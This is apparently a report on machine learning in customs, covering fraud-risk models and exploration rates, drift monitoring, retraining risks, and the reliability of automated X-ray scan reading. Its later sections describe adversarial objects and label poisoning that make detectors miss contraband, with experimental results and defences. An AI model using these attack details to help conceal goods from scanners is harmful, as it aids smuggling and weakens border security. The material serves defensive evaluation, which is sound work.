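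One importer filed 59 declarations between January 2015 and August 2017, eight of them fraudulent, and the simulated system inspected none of them. An exploratory inspection then uncovered $71 in unpaid tax. After retraining, the DATE model flagged two later frauds by the same importer, worth $774 and $2,387. The mixed strategy, which combines exploration with exploitation, inspected 1,652 importers who cheated occasionally like this one, compared with 74 under pure exploitation.

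In a test at week 120, the model did best with 1% exploration in country M but 30% in country T.

### How ADAPT sets the exploration share

An administration cannot know the best share in advance. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method called ADAPT that chooses a new share every week, based on how much declarations have changed and on the results of earlier choices.

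1. An encoder taken from DATE turns every declaration into a list of 16 numbers, so that similar declarations lie close together. ADAPT does this for the past four weeks and for the incoming batch.
2. ADAPT measures the "earth mover's distance" between the two sets. If each set were a pile of earth, this would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other.
3. It divides the distance by the largest value that the distance could take, which gives a drift score s between 0 and 1.
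4. A procedure known as a multi-armed bandit keeps a weight for each of 21 possible exploration shares (0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%). The name comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.
5. ADAPT discards every share more than 25 percentage points away from s and draws one of the rest at random, favouring those with higher weights.
6. Officers inspect the chosen declarations. If the hit rate is above its recent average, the weight of that week's share goes up, and otherwise it goes down. The fraud model then retrains on the enlarged data.

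Suppose, for example, that each declaration is a single number, and that the recent declarations have the values 1, 1, 2 and 2 and the new ones 1, 2, 2 and 3. Turning the first set into the second with the least total change means moving two of the four values by 1, so the average distance is 0.5. The upper limit is the sum of the two sets' averages, 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, and the drift score is 0.5 / 3.5, or about 0.14.

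If s is 0.30, ADAPT draws a share between 5% and 55%. Suppose it draws 20% in a week with 10,000 declarations and a 10% inspection rate. Officers then inspect the 800 declarations with the highest scores and 200 random ones.

For the bandit, the reward for the share used in week t is

R = (h − h̄) / h

where h is that week's hit rate and h̄ is an average over all weeks that gives more weight to recent ones. The method multiplies the share's weight by exp(ηR / p), where η sets the speed of learning and p is the probability with which it drew that share. Dividing by p compensates for shares that ADAPT seldom tries.

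The drift score is an imperfect guide to the exploration share because it depends partly on where the encoder places zero. Adding 10 to every value in the example would leave the distance at 0.5 but cut the score from 0.14 to 0.02. A score of 0.30 therefore does not mean that 30% of trade is new.

### Results in four countries

Mai and colleagues tested ADAPT on import records from four African countries, each with 0.42 million to 4.17 million imports. Customs had inspected nearly all of these imports, so the researchers knew which were fraudulent. They used XGBoost to pick likely frauds and random selection for exploration. They set the inspection rate in the tests at 10%, but lowered it to 2% for country M because fraud there was so easy to predict.

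The table shows normalised precision over the last six months of each simulation. Normalised precision is the hit rate divided by the best hit rate possible with the same number of inspections. The last column gives the fixed share that worked best in hindsight.

| Country | Imports (millions) | No exploration | Random only | ADAPT | Best fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 4.17 | 0.096 | 0.100 | 0.391 | 0.447 (10%) |
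| C | 1.90 | 0.264 | 0.102 | 0.298 | 0.299 (20%) |
| N | 1.93 | 0.874 | 0.100 | 0.857 | 0.874 (0%) |
| M | 0.42 | 0.964 | 0.023 | 0.870 | 0.964 (0%) |

In country T, the model without exploration ended up no better than random selection. At the country's average fraud rate, its score of 0.096 corresponds to a hit rate of roughly 8%, and ADAPT's 0.391 to about 32%. The gap was widest for importers new to the system. ADAPT secured only 13.2% of the possible revenue from them, but the model without exploration secured 1.1% and in some periods found no fraud by new importers.

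In countries M and N, pure exploitation was best, and exploration made ADAPT somewhat less accurate. Kim and colleagues had found that 10% random exploration slightly increased revenue in the same two countries. They used DATE instead of XGBoost and inspected 10% of imports in country M, so whether exploration slightly helps or hurts probably depends on the set-up. Exploration here brings a modest loss in stable countries and a large benefit in country T.

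The case for ADAPT is weaker than the case for exploring. A fixed exploration share of 10% beat it in country T, and a fixed share of 20% matched it in country C. Nobody would have known those shares beforehand, but Mai and colleagues' results for country T suggest that anything from 10% to 30% would have worked well there. The bandit on its own did poorly, with a normalised precision of 0.510 in country N against ADAPT's 0.857. This isn't surprising, since five years of weekly decisions allow only about a dozen tries for each of 21 shares. An administration with few technical staff could start with a fixed 10% share and lose little.

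A higher drift score was associated with worse performance. In country T, the score's correlation with the revenue secured by the model without exploration was −0.55. In country C after 2018, it was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The scores for countries C and N both settled at about 0.2, yet exploration helped in C but not in N. A score computed from the declarations alone can't show whether the change it measures is harming the model's performance.

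### Drift alarms while the truth is late

Many organisations use similar alarms to monitor their models because they can see input data immediately but learn the true outcomes only later. Customs agencies get inspection results quickly, but they may discover fraud in a released shipment only in an audit months later, if ever.

A common alarm is the population stability index, which compares the shares of each category in an old and a new period:

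PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose that 60% of furniture imports used to come from country A, 30% from B and 10% from C, and the shares are now 30%, 40% and 30%. The population stability index for this change is 0.46. Financial firms often treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift, so this change would set off an alarm whether the factories had moved or exporters had merely changed the labels.

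In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) tested how far such alarms can substitute for true outcomes, using 590,540 online card payments over six months rather than customs declarations. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first month of data and altered the other five months in different ways. Three monitors tracked the model's inputs, scores and uncertainty without access to the true outcomes.

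The monitors detected the change in all five months when Solozobov added noise to the inputs, and also when both the inputs and the fraud labels changed. When only the labels changed, they detected nothing in any month. By the last month, Solozobov had relabelled so many frauds as legitimate that the recorded fraud rate was 0.2%. The model was almost useless against the new labels, but every monitor showed the same reading as when nothing had changed.

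The monitors fail here because they use only X and scores that depend only on X. No monitor of this kind can detect a change in P(Y | X) if P(X) stays the same. Fraudsters have a reason to cause this sort of drift, because declarations that look like ordinary trade are less likely to be inspected.

The perfect detection in the other tests is less impressive than it sounds, because the noise was strong and real drift is often subtler. In the first month with noise, the alarm went off even though the model performed just as well. Its F1 score, which combines hit rate and detection rate, was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it. Such an alarm shows that the model is handling unfamiliar data, but it can't show that the model has become less accurate.

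Drift is easier to detect in fields where forecasts can soon be checked against outcomes. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for supply-chain forecasting, compares its forecasts with what actually happened, combines that check with others, and raises an alarm when three out of four agree. The paper reports that the system detected 98% of drifts, with a median delay of five days. Customs can compare predictions with outcomes only for the shipments it inspects.

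Solozobov suggests other indirect signals, such as how often staff override the model or how often two different models disagree, but does not test them. Two customs models trained on the same inspection records would tend to share the same gaps. Inspecting a random sample of the affected trade is a more dependable response to an alarm. Some random inspections also have to continue when there is no alarm, since the most dangerous changes may not trigger one.

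### Risks of retraining

Retraining on recent inspections is the usual remedy for drift. Kim and colleagues retrained every week, but their simulation gave the model the correct answer for every declaration it selected. Real inspection results contain mistakes, most likely with a new kind of fraud that officers haven't learned to recognise. Suppose officers inspect 100 declarations using a new undervaluation scheme and notice the fraud in 20. The training data then have a 20% fraud rate for a pattern that is always fraudulent. The retrained model may rank such declarations below familiar risks, giving officers fewer chances to learn about the scheme.

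Someone can also corrupt the labels on purpose. Solozobov points out that when true outcomes arrive late, false labels can enter the training data before anyone notices. Faster retraining helps a model follow real changes in trade but leaves less time to catch false labels. Repeat inspections by a second officer help too, provided they happen before the results enter the training data. Customs can also compare the new model with the old one on random inspections that neither was trained on.

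Retraining can also erase patterns that are still useful. If customs trains a model only on the latest few months of data, a model updated in spring may have no examples of a fraud that returns every December. The same can happen when officers catch a scheme reliably. Traders give it up, it disappears from the recent data, and the retrained model stops giving it high scores, so the scheme can come back.

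Kim et al. and Mai et al. avoided this by retraining on all the inspection results they had accumulated. That keeps the old patterns but slows the response to new ones, because after five years the latest month may make up only about 2% of the records. Old records can also mislead after a change in the law, as with American parcels declared at just under $800. One compromise is to give recent results more weight. Another, which Kim et al. mention for recurring drift, is to combine several models and replace only the obsolete ones.

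Customs can test for this kind of loss by keeping a file of confirmed frauds from earlier years and scoring it with every new model. A lower detection rate on those cases does not always mean the new model is worse, since some of the schemes may no longer be profitable. But tariffs can return, and so can the frauds that went with them, so an administration should know which old schemes a new model would miss before adopting it. It should also keep the old model in case the new one fails.

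## Errors in automated reading of X-ray scans

A risk model relies on the importer's declaration, while an X-ray scan provides evidence about the goods themselves, which a false declaration does not change. Officers at a busy port cannot study every scan for long, so customs administrations are turning to software that automatically analyzes X-ray scans or computed tomography (CT) scans, which are three-dimensional images built from X-rays taken at many angles. This software makes mistakes even when nobody is trying to deceive it.

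### How a scan becomes an image

A typical cargo scanner, as Jaccard, Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Detection of concealed cars in complex cargo X-ray imagery using deep learning*, describe it, sends a tall, narrow X-ray beam through the container to a column of detectors on the other side. The container or the scanner moves along, and the machine joins the columns into a picture. The goods absorb or scatter part of the beam, which is called attenuation. For a beam of a single energy and one material,

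I = I0·exp(−μx)

where I0 is the intensity of the beam before it reaches the goods, I is the intensity behind them, x is the thickness of the material and μ is how strongly it attenuates X-rays. When objects lie one behind another, their effects add up:

I = I0·exp(−(μ1x1 + μ2x2 + …))

Each pixel records only the total absorption along the beam's path, so it does not show which object is in front or whether the beam passed through a lot of wood or a little steel.

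The formula also means that the share of the beam that gets through a stack of objects is the product of the shares that get through each one. Suppose a hidden package lets 90% of the beam through. Behind furniture that lets 50% through, the package lowers the reading from 50% to 45%, but behind machinery that lets 1% through, it lowers the reading only from 1% to 0.9%. If random noise shifts the readings by 0.2 percentage points, the package is still obvious behind the furniture, but the noise hides it behind the machinery. Better software cannot recover it from that image, so customs would need a stronger beam, another angle or a physical inspection.

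High-energy X-rays penetrate 11 to 13 inches of steel, compared with about 4 inches for low-energy X-rays, but they show thin and light objects less clearly, according to GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025). Some scanners measure two energies, which helps to identify materials. Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) explain in *CRaFT-XDet* that in baggage scanners the lower energy responds strongly to atomic number and the higher one mainly to density. Where objects overlap, however, the scanner measures their materials in combination.

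### Known items, anomalies and declared goods

To find known items, developers train a model on scans in which people have marked, for example, guns or cigarettes. The model then draws a box around anything similar and gives it a score. In anomaly detection, the model instead learns what ordinary scans look like and flags departures from them, such as a block of different density among identical sacks. This can catch items that nobody has marked before, but it also flags lawful cargo that is unusual.

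The software can also estimate what the goods are and compare the result with the declaration. This would help detect false HS codes as well as smuggling, but early results were poor. Jaccard and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which software sorted container scans into 92 groups of HS codes by their patterns of light and dark. It ranked the right group first for 31% of the scans and in the top five for 65%, while a single random guess would be right about 1% of the time. If customs had questioned every declaration that differed from the software's first choice, it would have questioned 69% of the honest ones. Accepting any of the top five would reduce this to 35%, but would also clear false declarations whenever the real goods looked similar to the declared ones.

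Customs administrations have since become more ambitious. Dutch Customs' *Automated X-ray image interpretation* (2023), a set of slides, lists models for recognising the top 300 goods in containers, six often undervalued items in parcels, and drug-related anomalies in refrigerated containers. The slides give no error rates, but they offer the rule of thumb that anything visible in an image "can be trained into an algorithm" if there are enough well-annotated images. However, dense cargo often hides objects from view, and there are often too few well-annotated images of rare contraband.

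### Dense and cluttered loads

Software can flag parts of a load that are too dense to read. CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), a Swiss survey of ten companies that sell detection software for airport baggage, found that many products have such a "dark alarm". The alarm alerts operators to areas where the software might otherwise miss something without warning, but dense lawful goods also trigger it.

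For containers, the extra alarms could use up all the time officers have. In *Analysis of the Frequency and Detectability of Objects Resembling Nuclear/Radiological Threats* (2019), Henderson searched 122,500 scans from a European port for large, very dense regions like those a nuclear device or heavy shielding would produce. Assuming none of the containers held such a threat, the false alarm rate was about 2%. Cargo security schemes have usually tried to flag no more than about 2% of containers for all reasons combined.

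Clutter causes less predictable errors. Jaccard and colleagues built a detector for cars hidden in containers. It gave low scores to tyres stacked neatly in profile, but much higher scores when the tyres lay at different angles. Bulk materials scored low when they filled the container evenly and higher when more of the background was visible. Two traders who ship the same goods could therefore have very different numbers of false alarms because they pack them differently.

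Several vendors told CASRA that their software is worse at detecting many items in certain orientations or under other objects. A second view helps because an object that is hard to recognise from the side may be clear from above. Airport scanners often provide several views, but container scanners usually provide only one, at a lower resolution. On the machine that Jaccard and colleagues used, a pixel covered about 6 mm, so a part 2 cm wide would span about three pixels.

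### Rare targets and new kinds of goods

Ports produce huge numbers of scans of lawful cargo and very few of any particular kind of contraband. Jaccard and colleagues had 79 images containing a total of 192 cars. They enlarged the set by cutting many slightly shifted windows around each car, which gave about 140 times as many examples. They then trained the model 79 times, each time leaving out one car image and testing on it, and measured false alarms on 10,000 images without cars.

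The detector found the cars in all 79 images that contained them and raised a false alarm on 0.22% of the others. The researchers set the threshold at the highest value that still caught every car, so the detection rate was bound to be 100%, and the informative result is the low false alarm rate. Even if they had set the threshold without using these images, 79 detections out of 79 would be compatible with a miss rate of nearly 4%.

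About two-thirds of the false alarms came from other vehicles, such as vans and motorbikes, so an importer of motorbikes would have a false alarm rate far above the average of one in 454 containers. The average would also rise as customs added detectors for other items. If 50 detectors each had a false alarm rate of 0.22% and their errors were independent, together they would flag about 10% of lawful containers.

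Cars are also large and similar in shape. Adding images beyond the first 50 barely improved the car detector, whereas most of the baggage vendors told CASRA they need hundreds or thousands of images for each type of item. Drugs in cargo come in many shapes and can be tiny compared with the container around them, so success with cars is weak evidence that automated detection will work for drugs.

Developers often fill gaps in their training data with synthetic images, made by inserting a scan of an item into a scan of ordinary baggage or cargo. Forrest (2023), in *Development and Deploying Algorithms and Data for CBP*, gives an example from passenger luggage at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. A model trained only on synthetic images was 61% accurate, one trained only on real images was 72% accurate, and one trained on both was 77% accurate.

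People who work on these systems disagree about how serious the shortage of scan images is. A February 2026 study of software for screening baggage and fast parcels, summarised in the EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026), describes the systems as "data constrained" and recommends a shared European image library. Forrest argued that American developers already had enough scans, both real and synthetic, and that the obstacles were access to the data and the lack of a way to move systems from the laboratory to the border. Both may be right, since developers elsewhere cannot use images that an agency holds but cannot share.

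A larger library would still become outdated. The EU study points to a relative increase in seizures of separate firearm parts, which are smaller than whole guns, and to guns made with 3D printing, carbon-infused polymers or aluminium. These materials differ in density from conventional ones, so they look different in a scan. A detector trained on steel pistols may miss such guns even though it still works as it did when it was tested. New lawful products cause false alarms, particularly in anomaly detectors, until developers add them to the training data.

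### Moving software to another scanner

Scanners differ in beam energy, viewing angle, resolution and the colours they use for different materials. Jaccard and colleagues took all their images from one machine and warned that other scanner models might need their own calibration.

An early study at Durham University had encouraging results. In *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues trained several models on each of two sets of baggage scans and tested them on both. One set came from a Smiths Detection machine and showed guns and knives that researchers had placed in cabin bags. The other came from a Nuctech machine in a metro system. The table shows the average precision of two of the models. This measure combines hit rate and detection rate over all possible thresholds into a number between 0 and 1.

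| Trained on | Tested on | Faster R-CNN: guns | Faster R-CNN: knives | RetinaNet: guns | RetinaNet: knives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiths | Smiths | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Nuctech | Smiths | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Nuctech | Nuctech | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Smiths | Nuctech | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Faster R-CNN performed almost as well on the unfamiliar scanner, and on the Smiths images it did better after training on Nuctech images. RetinaNet's score for knives on the Smiths images fell from 0.73 to 0.66. Whether software still works well on a different scanner therefore depends on the model and the item.

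The CRaFT-XDet paper, from 2026, reports less reassuring results for a newer model. Hossain and colleagues designed the model to rely on features of the objects rather than of the scanner or the background. They trained it on one public dataset, SIXray, and tested it on two others without retraining. Their lenient score counts a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box is at least 50% of their combined area. Their strict score averages the results over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%.

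| Dataset | Images | Lenient score | Strict score | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIXray (training source) | 13,728 | 0.939 | 0.802 | 87.9% |
| OPIXray | 8,885 | 0.885 | 0.420 | 84.0% |
| HiXray | 45,364 | 0.817 | 0.495 | 79.8% |

The lenient score falls by 6% and 13%, and the strict score by 48% and 38%. The model still detects most items in unfamiliar images but places its boxes much less accurately. This hardly matters for a suitcase, but in a 40-foot container, officers may open the wrong pallets, find nothing and record a false alarm. The model also misses 20% of items on HiXray, compared with 12% on SIXray.

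These numbers call for caution. Hossain and colleagues had no record of which scanner produced each image, so they grouped the training images by background. They also do not explain how they matched item types across the three datasets. In both studies, the bags and items changed along with the scanner. Scanning the same bags on two machines would isolate the scanner's effect.

Neither study used container scans. Most public datasets show baggage, and among the benchmarks Hossain and colleagues review, they describe only CargoX as covering cargo containers. A customs administration can use the baggage results to decide what to test, but not to predict how well a product will read container scans.

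### Vendors' claims and outside checks

The vendors that gave CASRA figures reported detection rates above 80%, and often above 90%, for almost all types of item, with false alarm rates from almost zero to 10%. CASRA warned against comparing the detection rates, because each vendor had used its own set of items. A company that tested on large pistols in tidy bags could report a better figure than a competitor with better software. The EU study found in 2026 that it was still difficult to verify vendors' claims independently.

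Small tests leave detection rates uncertain. Forrest's slides include one vendor's results for staged scans of firearms on four cargo scanners. The software found 14 of 15 and raised one false alarm. With so few scans, the true detection rate on similar scans could be anywhere from 68% to almost 100%.

Some software that reads X-ray scans at airports is now independently certified. The July list of certified products from the European Civil Aviation Conference, or ECAC (2026), specifies the software version, the scanner models and even the trays. The approval covers only that combination and only cabin bags, so it does not carry over to container scanners. Certification can also reduce human checking. Smiths Detection (2026) announced that its certificate cleared the way for "alarm-only screening", in which officers look only at images that the software has flagged, so they are unlikely to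 notice what it misses.

The US audit by GAO covered scanners at land borders, where officers still read the images. CBP had set three key performance measures in 2015 but had clearly defined only one, the share of time the machines are available. Officials did not know how to measure the other two, which concern the inspection of high-risk and targeted cargo. None of the three tracks how much contraband the scans reveal. In January, GAO (2026) told Congress that it would monitor CBP's progress on its recommendations, which include defining these measures.

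The audit's figures also give a rough baseline for software. In the 2024 fiscal year, officers referred about 43,000 vehicles for further inspection after scans at the newer drive-through machines. Between May 2024 and May 2025, those machines contributed to 82 seizures. The periods overlap only partly, but well under 1% of referrals seem to have ended in a seizure. Software that sent fewer lawful vehicles to inspection would save a great deal of work even if it found no more contraband.

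CBP awarded three contracts for anomaly-detection algorithms in 2023, and a fourth for independent review. FedScoop's *CBP still working toward anomaly detection algorithms at the border* reported that the algorithms were still in testing and that the agency planned to give developers about a million images of trucks and cars. MeriTalk's *CBP Seeks AI/ML Tools to Speed Border Image Analysis* reports that on April 30, 2026, CBP was again asking industry for tools to read its large-scale scans.

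### India's in-house system

India has gone further and uses such software at its seaports. Three officials of its customs board, Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution*, describe a system that the administration began to develop in 2022. Risk rules first select consignments for scanning, and four models then analyse each image:

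- A product classification model identifies the goods and proposes tariff codes.
- An object detection model marks where particular objects are.
- A heterogeneity model judges whether the load looks as uniform as the declared goods should.
- A weight model estimates whether the weight fits the density of the declared goods.

Combining the models is sensible because they have different weaknesses. A carton of cigarettes among air fresheners may be too light to affect the weight estimate but still break up the uniform pattern in the image. If the whole load is the wrong product, the image may be uniform, and only the classification or the weight can reveal the error. All four models still depend on the same image, so they can all miss something that dense cargo hides.

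Officers receive the models' results while examining the image themselves, then mark it "suspicious" or "not suspicious". The officials report finding firecrackers in a consignment of "miscellaneous items", cosmetics among garments, and cigarettes in cargo declared as air fresheners. They also report a higher hit rate, but do not publish the old or new rate or estimate how much contraband is missed. The seizures show that the system can find real misdeclarations in containers, which the baggage studies cannot show, but they do not show how often it does so.

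Utpat and colleagues offer practical lessons that are more useful than their performance claims. They advise administrations to decide what they want to find before choosing a model, and to label images carefully, since wrong labels reduce accuracy. The main difficulties were scarce data, cost, compatibility and training. India wants its scanners to use a common image format developed through the WCO, but was still working with other formats when the article appeared. The models also need regular performance reviews, feedback from the officers who read the images, and retraining whenever customs adds a new class of object.

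### Testing with known answers

Before a customs administration relies on a product, it can run an acceptance test on its own scanners and cargo, because factory results are not enough. GAO reports that newly installed American scanners failed tests on site because of heat, sand and wind that the factory tests had not allowed for. Local cargo can also cause the software to make errors. The test needs thousands of scans of lawful cargo to measure false alarms, and scans with planted items to measure detection. Even if the software finds all the items in a test with 60 planted items, its true miss rate could be as high as 5%.

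An acceptance test covers only the items staff thought to plant, in the places they thought to put them. It also measures the software's performance only on the date of the test. Forrest criticised the attitude that the job is finished once a product is bought, because models need continuing maintenance. Another test is needed after a new software version is installed or a detector is repaired.

Threat image projection makes frequent testing easier by inserting images of prohibited items into real scans. The fractions of the beam that overlapping objects let through multiply, so if a pixel behind the furniture shows 40% of the beam and the item alone would let 70% through, the combined pixel should show 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%. Jaccard and colleagues used this multiplication to place images of goods over images of cars and study how well their detector performed. Customs can insert items into a few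 scans every day, record whether the software or the officer finds them, and then reveal the test so that nobody opens a container to look for an item that isn't there.

Threat image projection, which inserts images of contraband into real scans, gives a detection rate for the inserted items, which may be easier or harder to find than real contraband. The image library contains only known items. The method multiplies the item's image with the scan, which is an approximation because a real beam contains many energies and dense cargo absorbs some more than others. Software can also learn to recognise slight traces of the editing, especially if developers trained it on images made in the same way, and then it will do better in the test than at the port. Customs should therefore withhold the test images from the developers and sometimes scan a real planted object for comparison. Projection also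 does not test the physical search, because there is no contraband in the container to find.

A high overall detection rate can hide poor detection in some types of cargo. Suppose a port inserts 900 test items into light cargo and 100 into machinery, and the software finds 855 of those in light cargo and 45 of those in machinery. Its overall detection rate is 90%, but it misses more than half of the items in machinery. If machinery grew to half of the port's trade, the overall rate would fall to 70% without any change in the software. Separate results for each scanner and type of goods would show the weakness in advance.

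Dividing the results by scanner and type of goods also leaves fewer tests in each group. A port with five scanners and 300 types of goods would have 1,500 groups. It is more practical to combine goods that look similar in a scan and to test the dense and cluttered groups more heavily. The groups are usually based on the declarations, so a container with a false description ends up in the wrong group.

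### Opening containers that the software cleared

All these tests use items that customs chose. To find out what real contraband the software misses, officers have to open some containers whose scans it marked clear, including a random sample. As with risk scores, a random sample of practical size may contain none of the rarest contraband, and officers may overlook contraband that is there.

A second officer can check many more containers by rereading cleared scans than a team can by opening them. This review catches items the software failed to recognise, but only if they are visible in the image.

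Stored scans help to show whether the software missed visible drugs or the image didn't show them. When police seize drugs inland and trace them to a container, customs can retrieve its scan. If the drugs are visible, customs can add the image to the training data and run the updated model on old scans from other ports to look for the same concealment method. If even an experienced officer who knows where the drugs were can't see them, retraining won't help, and similar cargo needs a different scanner or a physical search.

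## Deliberate concealment from automated scanners

Smugglers can try to get contraband past an automated scanner in two ways. Ordinary concealment keeps the contraband from showing clearly in the image, so neither the software nor an officer can recognise it. The other method uses an adversarial object, which is designed to make an image-recognition model misread the scan. An officer who looked at the image could still recognise the contraband, but the software mislabels it or fails to label it at all.

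A dark alarm, which flags areas too dense to read, is more useful against ordinary concealment than better recognition software, which can do little about it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* requires airport equipment that searches for explosives to raise an alarm whenever an item prevents it from finding them. For the newer software that looks for weapons and other prohibited items, the regulation's general rule mentions only the items themselves and leaves the detailed standards to a separate decision. A customs administration can write the stricter rule into its own contracts, so that software never reports an area as clear when it could not read it.

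Software can learn to recognise some items that are only partly hidden. Xinhua's *AI helps detect smuggled seahorses, shark fins in airport scans* (2026) describes an Australian system for CT scans of luggage that detected 95% of shark fins, 96% of seahorses and 86% of sea cucumbers. Some of the scans imitated known smuggling methods. The test was small, with 298 scans made using only 68 samples, according to *Finding Nemo* (2026), an account from the study's publisher.

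### When officers see only flagged scans

Adversarial objects matter most when officers rely on software to choose which images they look at. Suppose the software detects a certain item 90% of the time, officers recognise it in 80% of the images they look at, and the software and officers miss items independently. Together they catch 98% of these items if officers look at every image, but 90% if officers see only flagged images and confirm every correct flag.

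If adversarial objects cut the software's detection rate to 30%, the combined rate for software and officers falls to 86% where officers read every image and to 30% where they see only flagged images. In the second case, each miss is a silent error.

Airports are moving towards this kind of alarm-only screening. Passenger Terminal Today reports that hold baggage screening has worked this way for years. Since April 2023, EU regulation has allowed software to analyse cabin-bag images from explosive detection scanners in place of a human screener. According to Bielby (2026), the Netherlands and Germany had already approved Smiths Detection's software before it received its European certificate for alarm-only screening. Customs agencies that want to reduce manual image reading may end up with the same weakness.

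### The X-Adv experiment

The main experiment on adversarial objects in X-ray scans is three years old. *X-Adv* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) packed such objects into boxes with everyday belongings and cutting tools, scanned the boxes on a commercial machine of a type common at stations and airports, and ran three research detectors on 80 of the resulting images. The table shows mean average precision, a combined measure of hit rate and detection rate, averaged over the types of item.

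| Detector | No adversarial objects | Best case for the attacker | Objects slightly moved | Objects placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 91% | 33% | 51% | 76% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95% | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| LIM | 96% | 29% | 51% | 77% |

The best case assumes the objects stay exactly where the attacker wants them. The contents of a bag shift in transit, so the last two columns are probably more realistic. Even random placement lowered the scores by 15 to 20 percentage points.

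This attack aimed to produce wrong labels. Mean average precision falls when a detector misses an item, but also when it labels a folding knife as scissors or marks something harmless, so a score of 33% does not mean that the detector missed two-thirds of the items. Either labelling mistake would still bring the image to an officer. Liu and colleagues also tried a version that aimed to make the detector report nothing. In a test on computer-altered images, the detector scored higher under this version than under the original attack (39% compared with 23%) but missed more items (1,632 compared with 1,274). This version would therefore be more dangerous under alarm-only screening.

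The effect also depended on the item. In the attacker's best case, DOAM's score fell from 83% to 3% for utility knives, but only from 84% to 66% for scissors. In a separate digital test on airport scans, the score for laptops hardly changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that a large item gives the detector much more information. If so, a container full of undeclared goods may be harder to disguise this way than a knife in a bag, but nobody appears to have tested this.

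The experiment also covered only four kinds of cutting tool in baggage, and no cargo containers. Liu and colleagues tested a commercial scanner, but they could not test the maker's own detection software because it was a trade secret. Their statement that even commercial systems "can still be easily deceived" therefore goes further than their evidence.

### Training detectors to resist adversarial objects

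Liu and colleagues tested two ways to train a more resistant detector. In the first, they added random patches to training images so that the detector learned to recognise items despite unfamiliar shapes nearby. In the second, called adversarial training, they generated attacks on the model during training and taught it the correct answers. The table shows the results on a public set of baggage images that the researchers altered digitally.

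| Training | Detector | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | DOAM | 74% | 23% |
| With added patches | DOAM | 74% | 47% |
| Ordinary | SSD | 72% | 19% |
| Adversarial | SSD | 73% | 53% |

Added patches recovered a little under half of the loss, and adversarial training recovered about two-thirds. The two methods were tested on different detectors, so this does not prove that adversarial training is better. Neither method noticeably worsened detection on unaltered images, which is a good reason to use them even if attacks are rare.

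On real scans, added patches raised DOAM's score under attack from 33% to 51%, and a detector with adversarial training scored 59%. Both remained far below the 91% they achieved on scans without adversarial objects. The 59% is also an average, and the same detector scored 89% for scissors but only 18% for utility knives. An administration that buys a "hardened" detector should ask for separate results for each item it cares about.

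Adversarial training worked only when the training attacks resembled the real ones. Liu and colleagues trained a detector against faint noise spread over the whole image, but this gave it little protection against adversarial objects.

They also trained a separate classifier to recognise tampered scans, using examples from an older attack. It correctly sorted only 57% to 63% of the baggage scans. Yet its AUC, the probability that a random tampered scan gets a higher score than a random clean one, was 97% to 98%. The classifier ranked the scans well, but the threshold it had learned from the older attack was wrong for the new one. Developers could correct the threshold with examples of the new attack, but customs would have none when a smuggler first used it.

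### Newer defences and newer attacks

Recent research on physical attacks has mostly used photographs of people, with the attacker trying to hide a person from a camera system. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a form of adversarial training that combines small, strong disturbances with faint noise over the whole image. The paper tests it against an older attack that covers a small area (a "patch") and two newer ones that cover much more of the person, using average precision as the score.

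| Defence | Patch attack | AdvTexture attack | AdvCaT attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Best result from ten defences without adversarial training | 64% | 6% | 6% |
| Best result from adversarial training with faint noise only | 56% | 31% | 40% |
| PBCAT | 78% | 60% | 56% |

The ten defences in the second row include filters that try to find and remove suspicious parts of an image. Some of them helped against patches, but they were almost useless against the newer attacks. A buyer who had seen only the patch results would have overestimated how safe these systems were.

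Much of PBCAT's advantage seems to come from the variety of disturbances in its training. A model that Li and colleagues trained only with patches scored 35% against the patch attack and less than 2% against the other two, no better overall than the undefended model. Adding faint noise to the training raised the scores to 73%, 25% and 20%. PBCAT's protection also depended on the detector, and with a different one it scored only 17% against AdvTexture.

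Most of these tests were digital. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are sufficient because attacks usually become weaker in the physical world, but the X-ray results give this only limited support. When Liu and colleagues compared digital attacks with real objects in the best positions, the scores were similar, and Faster R-CNN did slightly worse against the real objects (25% compared with 27%).

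*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports physical tests with people on camera in which the clothes defeated nine existing defences, not including PBCAT, with success rates above 64%. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) reviews defences for image classifiers and concludes that none covers every kind of attack. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues still listed sensitivity to adversarial disturbances among the weaknesses of X-ray detectors.

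A defence's score against known attacks is therefore best treated as an upper limit on its protection against new ones. Before buying, a customs administration can ask an independent team with full knowledge of the defence to attack the defended system, and repeat the test after major updates. The administration also needs protection that does not depend on the detector.

### Other views, sensors and records

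Running a second detector on the same image would be the cheapest extra layer of protection, but it may add little, because objects made to mislead one detector in the X-Adv tests also misled others. An extra layer helps most when it fails for different reasons than the existing one.

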